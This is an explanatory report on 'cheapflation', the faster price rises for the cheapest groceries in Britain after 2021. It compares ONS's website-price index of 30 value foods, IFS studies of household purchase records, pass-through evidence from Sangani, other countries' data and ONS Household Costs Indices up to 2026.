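Software collected prices every day from the websites of Asda, the Co-op, Iceland, Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Tesco and Waitrose. ONS identified products by keywords and used a list of exclusions to keep, for example, toffee apples out of "apples". It set a range of pack sizes for each item, such as 350g to 700g for sausages, and ignored products that were available for a week or less in a month. From the rest, it took the product with the lowest price per unit of weight or volume at each supermarket. A smaller pack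 at the same price therefore counted as a price rise.

To combine the supermarkets, ONS weighted each chain by its estimated importance to poorer shoppers. It multiplied the chain's national market share by the proportion of its stores in the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods, then scaled the results to add up to 1. Suppose chain A has 30% of the market and 12% of its stores in those areas, while chain B has 10% of the market and 4% of its stores there. The products are 3.6% and 0.4%, so the weights are 90% for A and 10% for B. Using market share alone, they would be 75% and 25%. The method assumes that people shop near home and that a chain's stores sell similar amounts wherever they are.

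ONS chose the foods and weighted the shops with poorer households in mind. But it combined the 30 items using CPI weights, so how much pasta counts relative to chicken depends on the spending of all households, not poorer households in particular.

### What ONS found

In the May release, ONS reported that prices of the cheapest products had risen by 6.0% in the year to April 2022, while the official index for food and non-alcoholic drinks rose by 6.7%. Prices of thirteen of the 30 items rose by more than 6.7%, with pasta rising the most (50%). Six fell, including potatoes (by 14%) and cheese (by 7%).

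By the October release inflation was much higher. ONS put the rise for the cheapest products at 17% in the year to September 2022, against 15% for official food inflation. Nine items had gone up by more than 20%, while four had become cheaper. The table shows a selection:

| Item | September 2021 | September 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable oil, 1 litre | 156p | 258p | +65% |
| Pasta, 500g | 38p | 61p | +60% |
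| Tea, 125g | 67p | 97p | +46% |
| Bread, 800g | 48p | 66p | +38% |
| Milk, 4 pints | 117p | 152p | +30% |
| Baked beans, 400g | 30p | 34p | +13% |
| Rice, 1kg | 89p | 89p | 0% |
| Beef mince, 500g | 210p | 195p | −7% |
| Orange juice, 1 litre | 83p | 76p | −9% |

The figure for vegetable oil is doubtful because prices for the cheapest oils were missing at some supermarkets, and in one case ONS tracked a more expensive oil instead.

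How much a household's grocery costs rose depended on what it bought. One that divided its money equally between pasta, bread, milk, tea and baked beans in September 2021 would have paid about 37% more for the same shopping a year later. One that divided its money equally between rice, mince, potatoes, yoghurt and orange juice would have paid about 1% more. Some households could have limited the increase by switching from pasta to rice. A kilo of pasta cost less than a kilo of rice in September 2021 (76p against 89p) but much more a year later (£1.22).

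The choice of weights makes less difference overall. A simple average of the changes for all 30 items in the October release is about 19%, only two percentage points more than the weighted figure. Using poorer households' own weights might change the result, but probably not drastically unless their spending is concentrated on the items whose prices rose fastest.

### Few prices and missing shops

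The study had at most seven prices a month for each item, one from each supermarket. The whole index used no more than 210 prices a month, compared with about 50,000 for official food inflation. One missing or mistaken price can noticeably change an item's result.

ONS also didn't know what people bought. It counted any product listed on a website, even if hardly anyone ordered it, and some websites showed the stock of just one store. The Press and Journal's *Cost of value foods like pasta and bread spirals* (2022) explains that the study left out Aldi and Lidl because customers couldn't shop with them online. That is a serious gap in a study of cheap food, since both chains compete on price. Their prices probably still had some influence on the index, because other supermarkets were matching them.

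Between its May and October releases, ONS made a small change to its rule for replacing missing products, which changed some of its prices for April 2022 considerably. The cheapest mince that month was £2.34 in the May release and £2.00 in the October one, and the cheapest potatoes were 75p in May's and 96p in October's. The overall rise for the year to April changed little, from 6.0% to about 7%. The overall figure therefore looks more reliable than the figures for single foods, which newspapers mostly quoted.

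### When a value line disappears

The rule for missing products matters most when a supermarket drops a value line. In the CPI, ONS normally replaces a discontinued product with one of similar quality. ONS told The Grocer that if a value product disappears with nothing similar to replace it, this "breaks the price chain" and the product leaves the index. If a shopper then has to buy a more expensive packet, the index doesn't record the extra cost as inflation.

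In its study of the cheapest products, ONS replaced a missing product with the next cheapest similar one only if the substitute's price fell within a permitted range. In the May release, the range was 20% either side of the missing product's price. In the October release, ONS applied the 20% to the highest and lowest prices in the current and previous month, so the range moved as prices rose.

Asda's rice shows how much the limit matters. Suppose seven supermarkets have equal weights, six of them sell rice at a steady 60p a kilo, and the seventh stops selling its 45p bag, leaving one at £1.18. Without a limit, this one supermarket's change raises the average price by 18%, from (6 × 60 + 45) / 7 = 57.9p to (6 × 60 + 118) / 7 = 68.3p. If the 30 items counted equally, that alone would add 0.6 points to the whole index.

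The limit allows a replacement to cost at most 54p, so the £1.18 bag can't replace the 45p one. ONS says it had ways of dealing with missing prices but doesn't explain them. If it kept using the last known price, the index for rice would not change.

The limit also applies when a cheap product arrives. The table gives three invented cases for a single supermarket, assuming that ONS carries forward the last price when no substitute qualifies. The index starts the year at 100 in each case.

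| Cheapest rice at the start | During the year | Index without a limit | Index with a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value bag, 45p | The value bag disappears and the next cheapest costs £1.05 | 233 | 100 |
| Ordinary bag, £1.00 | A 50p value bag arrives and the ordinary bag rises to £1.05 | 50 | 105 |
| Value bag, 45p | The value bag disappears for a few months and returns at 50p | 111 | 111 |

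In the last case, the two methods give the same result by the end of the year. During the year, the index without a limit would more than double and then fall back, the kind of volatility ONS wanted to avoid.

The limit would have ruled out most of the substitutions that mattered to Monroe. In the May release, ONS found that the next cheapest product cost at least 20% more for over two-thirds of the items, and over 50% more for four items. For most foods, the main index could therefore hardly reflect the loss of a value line. It measured whether cheap products that stayed on sale became more expensive, which was only half of Monroe's complaint.

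However, ONS reported that removing the limit would have made the index notably lower from February 2022 onwards, which would not have proved Monroe right. Some value products were missing from supermarket websites when the study began in April 2021 and appeared later. Asda put its 100 extra value products online in February 2022, which may be part of the explanation, although ONS doesn't name any supermarket.

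An index without a limit would have counted those arrivals as price cuts. The savings were real for people who shopped only online, but not for people who had already been buying the same products in a store. The starting date also matters, because Asda removed value products from its website over the two years to January 2022, and some may have gone before ONS collected its first price. If an index starts after a value line disappears and ends after it returns, it includes the price fall from the return but not the earlier rise from the removal.

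### Did cheap food rise faster?

People on both sides took the May release as support for their view. Monroe tweeted that it backed up the January research and that rises for value brands had been "much higher than average". The Food Foundation (2022), a charity, read the overall result as contradicting Monroe's observations. According to the July minutes of the UK Statistics Authority's *Advisory Panel on Consumer Prices* (2022), members noted that the media had focused on the largest increases, and asked ONS for a balanced commentary next time.

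Max Mosley, an economist at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, criticised both camps in *Take it from an Economist, Jack Monroe’s Argument is a Fair One*. He thought the study supported Monroe's basic point that averages hide large differences, but he found no convincing pattern of faster rises for cheap food. He also warned against drawing firm conclusions from a pilot with so few products and shops.

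That seems fair, but the study is stronger evidence against one version of Monroe's claim than Mosley allows. If cheap groceries in general had been rising several times as fast as other food, the products that ONS followed should have gone up by far more than 6% in the year to April 2022. For the claim to hold, prices for the missing shops and products would have to have moved very differently. The study could easily have missed a gap of a few points, though, and the two-point difference in September is too small to be good evidence of one.

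Other comparisons of shelf prices had conflicting results. The Grocer found that 18 value products at four supermarkets rose in price by only 0.3% on average in the year to May 2022, while their mid-range alternatives rose by 13.5%. It noted that supermarkets were spending heavily to match Aldi and Lidl on their cheapest lines. The consumer group Which? later found the opposite in *Poorest hit hardest by inflation as budget groceries soar in price*.

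| Year to | Source | Cheapest products | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | ONS | 6.0% | 6.7% (official food inflation) |
| May 2022 | The Grocer | 0.3% | 13.5% (mid-range alternatives) |
| September 2022 | ONS | 17% | 15% (official food inflation) |
| January 2023 | Which? | 21.6% | 15.9% (all supermarket food and drink) |

These figures come from different products, shops and methods, so they don't form a single trend. They are consistent with supermarkets holding down the prices of their cheapest lines in early 2022 and then letting them catch up, but differences in method could also produce the pattern.

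ONS has not published a third release. More website prices would have reduced some of the uncertainty, but they would not have shown which products people bought or what they did when the cheapest one was unavailable. Household purchase records can show both, and economists have used them to look for cheapflation, meaning faster price growth for the cheaper products within a category.

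## Household purchase records and faster price rises for cheaper products

Between 2021 and 2023, the cheapest groceries in Great Britain rose in price more than twice as fast as the most expensive ones, according to a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute in London. The paper's three economists had a record of what thousands of households bought, which ONS lacked when it tracked prices on supermarket websites.

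*Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (Chen, Levell and O'Connell, 2026) uses a panel from the market research firm Numerator. Panel members scan the barcodes of the food, drink, toiletries, cleaning products and pet food they bring home, and send in their receipts. The study follows the 19,030 households that recorded purchases in every quarter from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. Over that time the official index for food and non-alcoholic drinks rose by 29%.

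The purchases covered about 200,000 barcodes. Chen and colleagues merged near-identical ones into about 90,000 products, each a combination of brand and pack size, and sorted these into 238 categories, such as colas. They calculated each product's quarterly price by dividing the panel's total spending on it by the quantity bought. The price therefore reflects temporary discounts and also multi-buy offers, which the CPI leaves out.

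### Ten rungs from cheap to dear

Within each category, they ranked products by price per unit, such as pence per gram. A small jar of a brand usually costs more per gram than a large jar of the same brand, so they first estimated how unit prices vary with pack size in each category and removed that effect. They averaged each product's adjusted price over the first four quarters, then divided the products into ten rungs, each with about a tenth of the category's spending. A product stays on the same rung throughout.

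They call this a quality ladder, using price as a proxy for quality. The results on prices don't depend on whether the more expensive products are better.

Over the nine quarters, prices rose by 36.2% on the bottom rung, 32.3% on the second, 20.7% on the ninth and 15.8% on the top rung.

Ranking products by their starting price can produce this pattern by accident, because some products fall into the lowest price group only because they were unusually cheap at the start, and their prices then recover. But this should also have happened in the four earlier nine-quarter periods that the study covers, between 2012 and early 2020, and in those periods prices grew at much the same rate in every group.

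An earlier version of the paper, *Cheapflation and the rise of inflation inequality* (Chen, Levell and O'Connell, 2024), reports that households at the 10th percentile of spending put 15.4% of their grocery budget into the cheapest tenth of products and 7.2% into the most expensive tenth. Households at the 90th percentile put 6.8% into the cheapest tenth and 12.6% into the most expensive.

### The gap between households

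Chen and colleagues calculate a Laspeyres index for each household, the cost of its 2021 shopping at 2023 prices. The average rise was 26.2%. They call the index a household's exposure to inflation because it holds purchases fixed at exactly what the household bought in 2021.

Exposure was 7.5 percentage points higher for the tenth of households that spent least on groceries (after adjusting for household size) than for the tenth that spent most. There was no notable gap in any of the four earlier periods, although average exposure was also much lower then, between −3.9% and 6.1%.

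The gap between the lowest and highest income tenths was 4.4 points. Chen and colleagues offer two reasons why it is smaller. Panel members report income only in £10,000 bands, with everything above £70,000 in one group, which blurs the ranking. Income in a single year is also a worse guide than spending to how well off people are.

A third reason may be that households that always buy the value range spend less on groceries, so they rank lower by spending, whatever they earn. Ranking households by grocery spending therefore sorts them partly by the habit under study. Ranking by income avoids this problem, so the 4.4-point figure is safer for claims about poorer households, though imprecise income data probably make it a little too low.

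People's shopping habits had not changed much since the 2010s. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues combined households' shopping patterns from the earlier periods with the price changes of 2021 to 2023, and the resulting gap between low and high spenders nearly matched the actual one. When they combined recent shopping patterns with the earlier price changes, the gap vanished. Poorer households had already been buying cheaper products, but this put them at this disadvantage only when the prices of those products began rising fastest.

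Poorer households also pay slightly less for identical products, perhaps because they search harder for discounts. That advantage shrank by about half a point during the surge, so accounting for this change slightly widens the gap.

### Giving everyone the average shopping basket within each category

Chen and colleagues recalculated each household's index in stages to find out whether the gap came from the categories households buy (more bread, less wine) or from the products they choose within each category. They kept each household's share of spending on each category but replaced its choice of products within the category with the average household's.

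A hypothetical example with two categories shows the effect. Suppose cheap bread rises in price by 40% and expensive bread by 20%, while cheap coffee rises by 30% and expensive coffee by 10%. The poorer household spends 55% of its money on bread and the richer one 45%, and both spend the rest on coffee. Within each category, the poorer household spends 80% of its money on the cheap version and the richer one 20%.

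| Products within each category | Poorer household | Richer household | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household's own choice | 31.5% | 18.5% | 13 points |
| The average choice (half cheap, half dear) | 25.5% | 24.5% | 1 point |

In the second row, both households face the same price rises, 30% for bread and 20% for coffee. The only remaining difference between them is the poorer household's slightly stronger preference for bread.

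With the real data, the gap between low-spending and high-spending households fell almost to zero. Households still differed because some bought more from the categories whose prices rose fastest, but these differences had little to do with how much they spent.

The figures by household income that ONS published in early 2022 work like the second row of the table, so they could not have shown this difference.

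In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues replaced individual products with ten price tiers in each category and found a similar gap. Statisticians could therefore measure most of the gap without 90,000 price series, by sorting the products in each category by price and knowing which tiers each group of households buys from.

### Switching and trading down

Exposure overstates the harm if people can switch away from the products whose prices rise most. Suppose a household splits its tea budget equally between two brands, and the price of one goes up by 50%. Buying the same amounts would cost 25% more. In a standard economic model known as Cobb–Douglas, the household keeps spending the same share of its budget on each brand, so it buys less of the one that went up. The cost of staying equally well off then rises by about 22.5% (the square root of 1.5 is about 1.225).

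Chen and colleagues compared this model with what households did:

| Assumption | Average rise in cost | Gap by spending | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households buy the same amounts as in 2021 | 26.2% | 7.5 points | 4.4 points |
| They keep the same spending shares | 24.3% | 7.2 points | 4.2 points |
| They switch as the data suggest, at their 2021 living standard | 25.2% | 7.1 points | 3.8 points |
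| They switch as the data suggest, at their 2023 living standard | 26.0% | 6.0 points | 3.9 points |

Switching saved the average household about one point out of 26, roughly half of what the standard model predicts. Chen and colleagues infer that people were least willing or able to give up the products whose prices rose most. An index with a fixed basket does overstate inflation by ignoring switching, as Julian Jessop said, but only slightly for these groceries.

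The last row shows the change in spending shares. As prices rose faster than incomes, many households switched to cheaper products to save money. According to the 2024 version, the share of spending on the cheapest group of products rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, even though that group's prices rose most.

Switching to a cheaper product still saves money, but less than it used to. Suppose an expensive pack rose from £1.00 in 2021 to £1.16 in 2023, while a cheap one rose from 50p to 68p. These increases are close to those for the most expensive and cheapest products. Switching to the cheap pack would have cut the price by 50% in 2021, but by only 41% in 2023. A household that switched would also face a bigger increase if prices rose in the same way again, because its pack would go up by 36% instead of 16%.

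Buying cheaper products itself lowers a household's spending, so a link between the two doesn't show that people trade down because they are poorer. The study therefore compared each household's choices in one part of the shop, such as dairy, with its spending on everything else. The link still held, but it was weak. A 10% fall in real spending goes with a fall of about half a percent in the average rung.

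The effect on future exposure is also modest. Chen and colleagues applied the price changes of 2021 to 2023 again to what each household was buying by the end of that period. Costs would rise about 0.8% more for the tenth of households that had lost most from trading down than for the tenth that had lost least. The households that lost most had not been the most exposed at the start.

Trading down made costs rise more for every group, but the effect was somewhat smaller for low spenders, perhaps because many of them had few cheaper products left to switch to. So trading down didn't widen the gap between rich and poor, either.

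### The effect on the whole CPI basket

The goods in the panel account for about a fifth of household spending, from 23.3% for the lowest-income tenth of households to 17.5% for the highest. Chen and colleagues combined official spending and price data with their own grocery figures to see how much cheapflation matters for overall inflation.

With the same grocery inflation rate applied to every income group, prices rose 2.16 points more for the lowest income tenth than for the highest over the nine quarters, mostly because poorer households spend a larger share of their money on gas and electricity. The gap was 3.03 points, or 40.3% wider, when each group was given its own grocery inflation rate.

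The paper describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. A gap of 4.4 points on a fifth of spending comes to about 0.9 points overall.

The estimate assumes that the prices of cheap and expensive versions of everything else rose at the same rate, which may not be true. If cheap products' prices rise faster, prices within a category move closer together. Chen and colleagues looked for this narrowing in the price quotes that ONS collects for the CPI. By December 2023 the spread had clearly narrowed for groceries and leisure goods such as toys and books, and a little for clothing. Household appliances showed no clear change. So at least for groceries, the CPI price quotes contain signs of cheapflation that disappear when ONS averages the quotes.

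### The same rise in pence

The leading explanation for cheapflation is that the same increase in pence is a larger percentage of a lower price. Suppose more expensive wheat and fuel add 10p to the cost of a packet of pasta, whatever the brand, and shops pass on exactly 10p. A 29p pack rises 34% to 39p, while a 95p pack rises 11% to £1.05. Much of the price of the more expensive pack pays for things like branding and a larger profit margin, which don't rise just because the price of wheat does.

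*Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks* (Sangani, 2024) provides the best evidence that shops price this way. It found that when the raw material in petrol or food costs $1 more per unit, the retail price often goes up by $1 per unit. Even when firms pass on the full amount, a 10% rise in costs raises prices by less than 10%, because the cost is only part of the price. Other economists had concluded from these smaller percentage rises that firms absorb part of their cost increases.

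Coffee makes a good test because beans have a world market price. Sangani (2026), in *Cheapflation Cycles*, used sales records from more than 30,000 American shops and found that an extra cent on the cost of beans adds 1.01 cents to the retail price, with little difference between cheap and expensive coffee. The same increase in cents is a larger percentage of a lower price. A 10% rise in the price of beans raises prices by about 5.7% for the cheapest fifth of coffees and 1.8% for the most expensive fifth, based on figures in *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation* (2026), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

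Sangani then tested the idea on all the food that Americans buy to eat at home. In his model, each version of a product contains the same amount of raw material, and the rest of its price rises with wages. The gap in inflation between a cheap version (L) and a dear one (H) should then be:

πL − πH = (p/pL − p/pH) × (π − πw)

Here p is the average price in the category, pL and pH are the prices of the two versions, π is the category's inflation rate and πw is wage growth. Suppose the average price is £1, the cheap version costs 50p and the expensive one £2, while prices in the category rise by 12% and wages by 4%. The cheap version's price then rises by 20% and the expensive one's by 8%, so the gap is (2 − 0.5) × 8 = 12 percentage points. If prices in the category rise no faster than wages, there is no gap.

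Across about 42,000 combinations of product group and quarter, the actual gap was about 1.19 times the predicted one, which Sangani treats as close enough to 1. If firms added a fixed percentage to their costs, with a higher percentage on more expensive versions, the figure should have been below 1. He also found that cheapflation after 2020 was no larger than the formula predicts. It would have been larger if supermarkets had used the crisis to rebuild their profits on value lines, or if pandemic payments to poorer households had pushed up demand for cheap food.

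The model explains most of the variation since 2006 in the inflation gap between poor and rich Americans. Pass-through in cents accounts for 57%, and differences in how much each group spends on each category account for another 13%.

### Evidence from the Brexit vote

Nobody has run Sangani's test on British data for 2021 to 2023, when energy, labour and ingredients all became more expensive at once. But the 2024 version of the IFS paper examines an earlier and simpler shock. Around the June 2016 vote to leave the European Union, the pound fell 20% against the euro, which made European imports more expensive but had no direct effect on the price of British produce.

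Chen and colleagues studied fruit, vegetables, meat, cheese and honey, for which the panel data often include the country of origin. They split these products into a cheaper and a more expensive half by their 2015 prices. In the year after the pound fell, prices of the cheaper EU products rose about 7 points more than those of the more expensive EU products and those of British products. Among British products, the cheaper and more expensive halves had similar price changes.

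A weaker pound differs from the pasta example because it raises the cost of all imports by a similar percentage, not by the same number of pence. Cheap products' prices can still rise by a larger percentage if profit margins make up more of the price of expensive products. Suppose a cheap cheese costs the shop 80p and sells for £1, and an expensive one costs £1.20 and sells for £2. If both costs rise by 10% and the shop adds exactly that increase to its prices, the cheap cheese goes up by 8p, or 8%, and the expensive one by 12p, or 6%.

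The main doubt is whether costs rose by the same percentage for cheap and expensive products. If British transport and storage make up more of the cost of expensive imports, a weaker pound would raise their cost by a smaller percentage. Chen and colleagues think the opposite is more likely, because the same shops handle both. It is harder to explain why the price of the more expensive EU products hardly moved. Passing on costs in pence should have raised it somewhat, so shops may have been keeping those prices down for some other reason.

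If equal rises in pence cause cheapflation, equal falls should lower the prices of the cheapest products by the largest percentage. American coffee prices do behave like this. But in Britain between early 2014 and early 2016, when average exposure was −3.9%, prices changed by about the same percentage on every rung. Perhaps prices fell because supermarkets cut their margins, not because costs fell, but the IFS papers don't examine this.

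### Rival explanations

Another view is that makers of cheap products used their market power to raise mark-ups. In the model in *Do Poor Households Pay Higher Markups in Recessions?* (Becker, 2024), people shift to cheaper goods when times are hard, which gives the producers of those goods more market power. Becker found in American purchase data that as spending concentrates in one quality tier, shoppers in that tier become less sensitive to price, which supports one step of the argument.

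If shops only pass on costs, cheap and expensive products should go up by similar amounts in pence. If mark-ups on cheap products are also growing, cheap products should go up by more than that. Sangani's figure of 1.19 is slightly but clearly above 1, so Becker's mechanism may contribute, but it would be a minor cause compared with the fact that the same rise in pence is a larger percentage of a lower price.

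Others have proposed further causes without testing them against each other. Cavallo and Kryvtsov (2024), in *Price Discounts and Cheapflation During the Post-Pandemic Inflation Surge*, suggest that cheap products depend more on basic materials and long supply chains, both of which suffered after the pandemic. They also note that retailers were improving their own brands at the time, so part of the price rise may reflect better quality.

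### Cheapflation in other countries

Cavallo and Kryvtsov studied food prices from the websites of large retailers in ten countries. They ranked products within narrow categories by their 2019 prices, then followed the cheapest quarter of products and the most expensive quarter from January 2020 to May 2024. Cheapflation, the faster rise in prices of cheaper products, appeared in all nine countries that had usable unit prices. The table leaves out Argentina, where prices rose more than thirtyfold.

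| Country | Cheapest quarter | Dearest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 37% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 23% |
| Canada | 34% | 22% |
| France | 30% | 20% |
| United States | 30% | 22% |
| Germany | 29% | 15% |
| Italy | 29% | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 24% | 18% |

Cheap products rose in price faster than expensive ones only while inflation was high. By 2024 both were rising at similar rates again, but cheap products still cost more relative to the rest than they had in 2019. Re-ranking the products every quarter reduced the gap between their price increases but didn't eliminate it.

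The study also used purchase records from about 12,000 Canadian households. Their regular prices would have risen by 17.3% between January 2020 and December 2023 if shoppers had kept dividing their spending between cheap and expensive brands in the same way. With the shift towards cheaper brands included, the rise was 20.1%, because more of the money was going to the brands whose prices were rising fastest. As in Britain, people who switched to cheaper brands still paid less per packet, but the faster price rises removed part of the saving.

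Official US figures miss most of the gap in food inflation between poor and rich households. NBER reports that, in detailed sales records, food prices rose 2.4 points more for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth between 2021 and 2023. In income-based indices that use official price series, the difference was only 0.3 points. Those series treat all roasted and instant coffee as one category, for example.

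Earlier American studies had found inflation gaps between richer and poorer households in calmer times. Chen and colleagues report Xavier Jaravel's finding that prices rose steadily faster for poorer Americans between 2004 and 2015. Cavallo and Kryvtsov cite his evidence on one likely cause: new products aimed at richer shoppers held down inflation for them. They also describe Argente and Lee's study of the Great Recession, which found higher inflation for low-income households and attributed almost half of the difference to changes in product prices. Richer households could limit the effect by switching to cheaper brands, while Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl found that poorer ones tended not to. Britain had no steady gap like the one Jaravel found, which is one reason the jump after 2021 stands out.

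### Why ONS found a much smaller gap

ONS had found the cheapest groceries only 2 points ahead of official food inflation in the year to September 2022, and slightly behind it in the year to April. That looks hard to square with a rise of 36% at the bottom of the ladder and 16% at the top, but the two studies measured different things:

| | ONS website prices | IFS purchase records |
|---|---|---|
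| Period | April 2021 to September 2022 | Third quarter of 2021 to third quarter of 2023 |
| Shops | Seven supermarkets, without Aldi and Lidl | Any shop the households used |
| Products | The cheapest version of 30 foods | About 90,000 products |
| Comparison | Cheapest products and average food inflation | Cheapest and dearest products |
| Missing products | Next cheapest, if close enough in price | Left out unless on sale at both start and end |

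Much of the difference comes from what was compared and when. ONS compared the cheapest products with an average, not with the dearest products. In the purchase records, prices of the cheapest products rose by 10 points more than the average household's shopping, which was half the gap between the cheapest and dearest products. Only about half of the surge had happened by September 2022. If the gap with the average grew in step with overall food prices, it should have been about 2 points in April and about 5 points in September. The ONS figures were about 3 points lower than that in both months.

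An index with at most 210 prices a month could be out by that much by chance, but another possible explanation is that it leaves out Aldi and Lidl. The IFS data include both chains, and their own brands appear as separate products on the ladder. Cavallo and Kryvtsov's sample probably leaves them out too, because its retailers sell both online and in shops, and its British gap is only 6 points. Chen and colleagues call that similar to their own result, though the gap there seems much larger, at about 16 points: the two bottom rungs rose by about 34% and the two top ones by about 18%. Cavallo and Kryvtsov cover a longer period and exclude discounts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but both studies of British website prices found less cheapflation than the purchase records show.

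The choice of products may also matter. ONS followed the single cheapest packet in each supermarket, while the bottom rung covers a tenth of spending in a category and so includes many products just above the cheapest. If supermarkets matched Aldi and Lidl by freezing the prices of the best-known cheap packets, as The Grocer's figures suggest, and raised those of slightly dearer products, ONS would have missed most of the increase.

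Chen and colleagues haven't tested any of these explanations. They could test most of them by repeating their calculation up to September 2022 with only the 30 foods and seven supermarkets that ONS used.

They tested whether products that come and go affect the result. About 7% of the panel's spending in the third quarter of 2021 went on products that nobody in the panel was buying a year later, and about 9% of its spending a year later went on new ones. They recalculated inflation from one quarter to the next, which keeps more products in the comparison, and separately applied a standard correction that counts a product's disappearance as a loss to the shopper and a new product as a gain. Neither change made a real difference to the gap.

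However, that correction probably doesn't settle Jack Monroe's complaint about vanishing value ranges, because it ignores how much more the next cheapest product costs. It depends on how much a household used to spend on the lost product and how easily shoppers in general switch between products. Suppose a household spends 2% of its grocery money on rice at 45p a kilo, the rice disappears, and the next cheapest costs £1.05 a kilo. Buying the same amount adds 2.7% to the household's grocery bill, but the correction adds only 0.7%, using the middle of the three values that Chen and colleagues tried for ease of switching.

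## What official indices by household group and supermarket till data can show

Since December 2023, ONS has published quarterly inflation rates for richer and poorer households, called the Household Costs Indices (HCIs). They show how rising energy bills hit poorer households harder. They can't show cheapflation, because ONS uses the same price rise for every group within each category of spending. The supermarket till records that ONS added to the CPI in 2026 cover every product sold but don't show who bought it.

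### What the indices cover

The HCIs are based on the payments households make, so they include costs the CPI leaves out, such as mortgage interest, stamp duty, Council Tax and credit card interest. They also count insurance premiums in full, whereas the CPI subtracts what insurers pay out in claims.

For university education, the CPI follows tuition fees, but the HCIs mostly follow graduates' loan repayments. In an ONS example, the repayments of a graduate earning £40,000 fell by 10.2% when the income threshold for repayments rose from £24,490 to £26,065 in April 2025. The HCIs count this as a fall in costs, although no university had cut its fees.

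The HCIs leave out the interest households earn on their savings. *On Household Costs Indices* (Weale and Aitken, 2021) argues that an index that counts interest paid should also take account of interest received, or it will overstate the pressure on households.

Every household counts equally within its group (democratic weighting). To calculate the weights, ONS takes a survey of about 5,000 households and scales their spending up to national totals. In its example, if a household accounts for 1% of the survey's spending on carpets, ONS assigns it 1% of national spending on carpets. ONS then works out how each household divides its budget and averages the results across the group.

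ONS ranks households by disposable income, adjusted for household size, and splits them into tenths. It uses the second tenth to represent low-income households and the ninth to represent high-income ones, because the lowest and highest tenths can contain unusual households whose spending distorts the results. The low-income inflation rate therefore does not describe the poorest tenth, whose shopping ONS used to choose its 30 cheap groceries in 2022.

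### One price for everybody's bread

ONS gives each household group its own spending weights but applies them to the same set of 87 price indices, one for each class of spending, apart from a few costs such as mortgage interest that it calculates separately. One of these classes is bread and cereals, which includes rice. ONS therefore assigns the same price rise for this class to a household that lives on value rice as to one that buys expensive sourdough.

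Equal weighting of households also stops at this level, because ONS's survey is generally too small to support separate weights for anything narrower.

ONS calls the lack of household-specific prices "a significant limitation". It cites Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl's 2017 study of American purchase records, in which about two-thirds of the variation in inflation between households came from the different prices they paid for similar goods. Only about 7% came from how households divided their spending between broad categories, the kind of difference the HCIs are designed to capture.

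The British figures are probably less extreme. *Improving price level data for different household groups* (Randolph, Spowage and colleagues, 2024), which ONS commissioned, gives three reasons: most British supermarket chains charge the same price for a product in all their stores, regulation limits differences in energy prices, and a few large firms dominate many retail markets. The American study also compared individual households, which differ more than the averages of large groups do.

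A supermarket can charge the same price for its value bread in every town and still raise that price faster than the price of its premium bread. So although national pricing probably makes differences between regions smaller, it gives little reason to expect less cheapflation.

### The record since 2021

The newest figures, in ONS's *Household Costs Indices for UK household groups* (2026), cover July to September 2026 and came out on 27 November. Costs for low-income households rose by 4.1% in the year to September, compared with 3.7% for high-income households. Three months earlier, the low-income rate had been slightly lower than the high-income rate.

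The table shows how much the gap has changed. The June 2025 figures come from the Royal Statistical Society's *Renters and low-income households suffer most from inflation*, and the rest come from ONS.

| Year to | Low-income households | High-income households | All households (HCI) | CPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 13.5% | 11.5% | 12.6% | – |
| September 2023 | 8.2% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
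| December 2023 | 4.5% | 5.6% | 5.0% | – |
| June 2025 | 4.1% | – | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| March 2026 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| June 2026 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% | – |
| September 2026 | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

The gap between the low-income HCI rate and the CPI rate partly reflects differences in the coverage and weighting of the two indices. In June 2025 the low-income rate was 0.5 points above the CPI rate, but the HCI rate for all households was also 0.3 points above it. The low-income rate was therefore only 0.2 points higher than the rate for all households.

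The latest figures are also provisional. Delays in processing the survey have kept ONS from updating the weights for 2026, so it is still using the 2025 weights and will revise the results later.

### Energy bills and mortgages

The gap between the inflation rates of low-income and high-income households was widest in October 2022, at 2.0 percentage points, mostly because of energy. Gas, electricity and other fuels made up 6.0% of the low-income basket and 3.3% of the high-income one. According to ONS, they added 2.38 points to the gap. Given the 2.7-point difference in weights, that corresponds to a price rise of about 88%. Mortgage interest narrowed the gap because high-income households spend more on it.

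By August 2023, mortgage interest was narrowing the gap by 1.33 points. The Bank of England had raised its interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25% in less than two years. Food was still pushing up costs more for low-income households, but by September the two groups' inflation rates were almost equal.

That near-equality illustrates what the HCIs miss, since they could not capture any of the cheapflation that the IFS economists found in household purchase records. The effect of cheapflation on the gap between the lowest and highest income tenths was roughly 0.9 points over two years, or a bit over 0.4 points a year. This is small next to the effect of energy in October 2022, but about as large as the whole gap in the newest release.

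High-income households had a higher official inflation rate than low-income households when Jack Monroe complained about the price of value pasta in January 2022. The gap lasted from July 2021 to March 2022 and reached 0.8 percentage points, mainly because high-income households spend more on transport, and second-hand cars and motor fuel were becoming more expensive. A group's overall inflation rate can therefore be low even while the prices of the cheapest foods it buys are rising quickly.

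Small gaps often conceal larger differences that offset each other. In March 2026, when the gap was 0.2 points, ONS estimated these contributions:

| Type of spending | Effect on the low-income rate minus the high-income rate |
|---|---|
| Food and non-alcoholic drinks | +0.22 points |
| Social and other rents | +0.17 points |
| Electricity, gas and other fuels | +0.13 points |
| Mortgage interest | −0.13 points |
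| Restaurants and hotels | −0.26 points |

(The remaining categories account for the rest.)

Energy was again the main reason the gap widened in summer 2026. The energy regulator, Ofgem, raised its cap on household bills by about 13% in July. Between June and September, energy's contribution to annual inflation rose by 0.84 points for low-income households and 0.43 points for high-income ones. That 0.41-point difference accounts for most of the half-point increase in the gap.

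Because the cap applies across most of the market, the assumption that everyone faces the same price rise is more reasonable for energy than for bread. The HCIs are therefore most useful when energy is the main cause of inflation, as it was in 2022.
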